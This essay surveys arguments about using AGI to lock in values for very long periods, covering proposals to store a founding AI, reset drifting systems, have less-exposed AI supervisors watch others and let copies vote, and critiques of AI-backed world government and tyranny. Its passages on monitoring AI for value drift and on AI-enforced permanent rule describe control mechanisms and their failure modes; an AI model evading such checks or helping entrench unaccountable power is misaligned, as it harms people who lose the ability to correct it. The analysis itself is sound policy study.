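In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The goal could be almost anything, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion. They do not claim that people will build such institutions.

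The first step is to preserve the goal. Later judges of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought of new cases. An institution could instead store an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and start a new copy whenever a new question arose. Keeping copies in many places would protect the system from accidents and random errors.

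The institution then has to act on the goal without changing it. AI systems that work in the world have to learn, and what they learn might alter their values. Finnveden and his co-authors would often reset the systems to a thoroughly tested state. Supervisors that had seen less of the outside world would watch the systems that had seen more. For important decisions, several copies of the original system would judge separately and vote.

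Voting is a powerful protection if the copies make mistakes independently. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a corrupted judgement, a majority of three will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. But copies of the same system probably share weaknesses, and an argument that corrupts one may corrupt them all. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving each copy the facts in a different order and comparing the results. If the copies disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question. At the extreme, it could stop all moral philosophy, which would keep its values stable even if they made no sense.

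Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about this step than about storing the goal or defending the institution. They also assume that somebody can align AI with the goal.

### A singleton

Their argument is strongest for an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. Such an institution could use slow, expensive and heavily tested AI systems, because it could stop anyone else from using faster ones. The alignment tax would still take resources, but it would not threaten the institution's position. Neither would a value cost, unless it was large enough to let a tiny opposition overcome an enormous disadvantage.

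A singleton would have to watch for people building weapons, organizing a rival power, or leaving to found one elsewhere. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case in which an AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the bill would be $7 trillion a year. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a singleton could manage with much less surveillance.

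Enforcement would no longer depend on human soldiers. Internal change would come mainly from drift in the AI systems or from processes the founders had chosen to allow, such as voting. The only outside competitors would be aliens. Carlsmith admits that a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness might lose to aliens that hadn't, but he guesses life is so rare that we may never meet any.

A singleton wouldn't need all this technology at first. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure it for another forty. He calls the point at which this process can continue indefinitely *lock-in escape velocity*.

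To stay in power permanently, though, the leaders would need each period to be safer than the last as well as longer. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting through the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

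### Dividing resources and defending them

The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean didn't have to compete with farmers before ships could reach them. Assadi uses them to show how strong defence can protect a way of life that would lose an open contest. If star systems were as easy to defend as those islands, groups could divide them up and live as they liked, without a world government.

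Monitoring would be simple because each group would mainly have to watch its own borders. Each would also enforce its own claim. An attack, the most serious form of defection, would fail against strong defence. But the arrangement depends on technology always favouring defenders. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks defence could become permanently dominant once no important inventions remain. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of space would also carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach.

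Values could change inside each territory without affecting the others. A dictator or a badly designed AI would ruin only one share of the future. But this separation would also protect a ruler who tortured his subjects, because neighbours who wanted to rescue them could not intervene.

Most of the competition would shift to the initial division. Giving each system to whoever arrives first would reward speed, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill allows for a division based on some principle of fairness, but a mistaken principle could last as long as a fair one. Later trade could move some systems to new owners, but final holdings would still depend heavily on the first ones. A division would need an agreement, or a power able to impose one, for long enough to settle who gets what, and could then survive with very little cooperation.

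Outsiders and latecomers would get nothing unless someone reserved a share for them. The groups inside the agreement would have to put enough resources into early defence and settlement to hold their shares, even if they would rather use those resources for comfort now.

### The case against control

*Singleton*, a short essay on world government, accepts that such a government would make nuclear war and pandemics easier to prevent, but adds that a stable world tyranny would itself be an existential risk. The economist Bryan Caplan explained in a 2005 Econlib post why such a tyranny might last longer than earlier ones. Totalitarian states survive only if each generation of leaders believes in the system. But a state with freer rivals has to let future leaders learn from the outside world to keep up, and what they see there may destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals,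 so it could stagnate without falling behind.

AI could remove the problem of succession as well, since a ruler might live indefinitely or leave power to an AI with the same aims. How much this would matter is uncertain. Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Coups and revolts presumably end most dictatorships first. Loyal AI soldiers would protect a ruler against those too, so the estimate may hardly apply to a dictator who had them.

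People living under a bad government today can sometimes leave. The Cato Institute objects that a world government would take away that choice, along with the pressure governments face when people and businesses can go elsewhere.

Good intentions would not prevent mistakes from becoming permanent. MacAskill points out that people may soon be able to choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that come after them. If moral progress depends partly on new generations that see things differently, a society could end that progress without coercing its citizens, by making its successors share its values.

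The power to limit competition would also be the most valuable prize anyone had ever competed for. MacAskill observes that locking in one's own values can look like a duty, because a rival might otherwise lock in worse ones. Liberals, communists and fascists could all reason this way. A long contest over performance and cost, which no one would have won quickly, might then become a race to be the first to control the institution meant to limit it. The losers would have more to fear than in an ordinary race, and in the racing model of Armstrong and his colleagues, teams take fewer precautions when they have more to fear from losing.

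### Carlsmith and Hanson

Carlsmith lists many of these dangers himself, including that guilds and monopolies perform badly and keep newcomers out. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where expansion-maximising values are concerned. He adds that people tend to picture a perfect version of such control and then get something else.

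Hanson has two worries about central control. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that a first world government would promise too much, leave people visibly worse off, and end with many of them vowing never to try again. The harm would be serious but temporary. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a government that works well but has the wrong goal. His example is futarchy, his proposed system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals while the population slowly shrank towards extinction.

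In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that weak governments left societies to compete, and that competition weeded out customs that didn't work. Stronger governments could let bad customs last longer. He concedes that they could also reverse cultural decline if they chose goals that helped their societies survive.

The best reply to Hanson is to keep limits on competition narrow. Assadi points out that a society can choose to have competition, as when it lets firms compete for customers under its laws. A government could ban a few kinds of agent and weapon and let firms, cities and ideas compete over everything else. This would preserve much of the experimentation Hanson wants. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes the related suggestion that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining the best final state of the world.

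Hanson's worry remains, because a government able to stop every expansion-maximiser could also do a great deal else. Its restraint would depend on its constitution and whoever interpreted it. An AI loyal to a narrow constitution might be a better guardian than a series of ambitious politicians, but only if its designers got the AI and the constitution right. Assadi thinks agreements among several powers may be more promising than a world government. They are easier to break, which also makes them easier to correct.

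### Slowing a race

A pause in AI development, or a shared speed limit, requires much less than any of these arrangements. A few laboratories and governments would have to keep to it for months or years, without having to agree on whose values should shape the future. It addresses the temptation to skip precautions in order to arrive first.

A pause does little to change the outcome of a long contest over performance and cost. If one type of system grows 5 per cent faster than another, stopping both for a year only delays the result by a year, and the split after 30 doublings is still 73:27. To change that split, people would have to reduce the faster system's advantage, limit what it could claim, or protect the slower one.

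A pause could still give governments time to prepare such rules while no competitor was large enough to refuse them. MacAskill's idea of securing ten years and then twenty could apply to treaties as well as to rulers. Under a two-year agreement, governments might fund better inspection methods, which would make a ten-year agreement easier to trust. They would have to choose those methods carefully, because surveillance that catches a secret AI project could also help a ruler stay in power.
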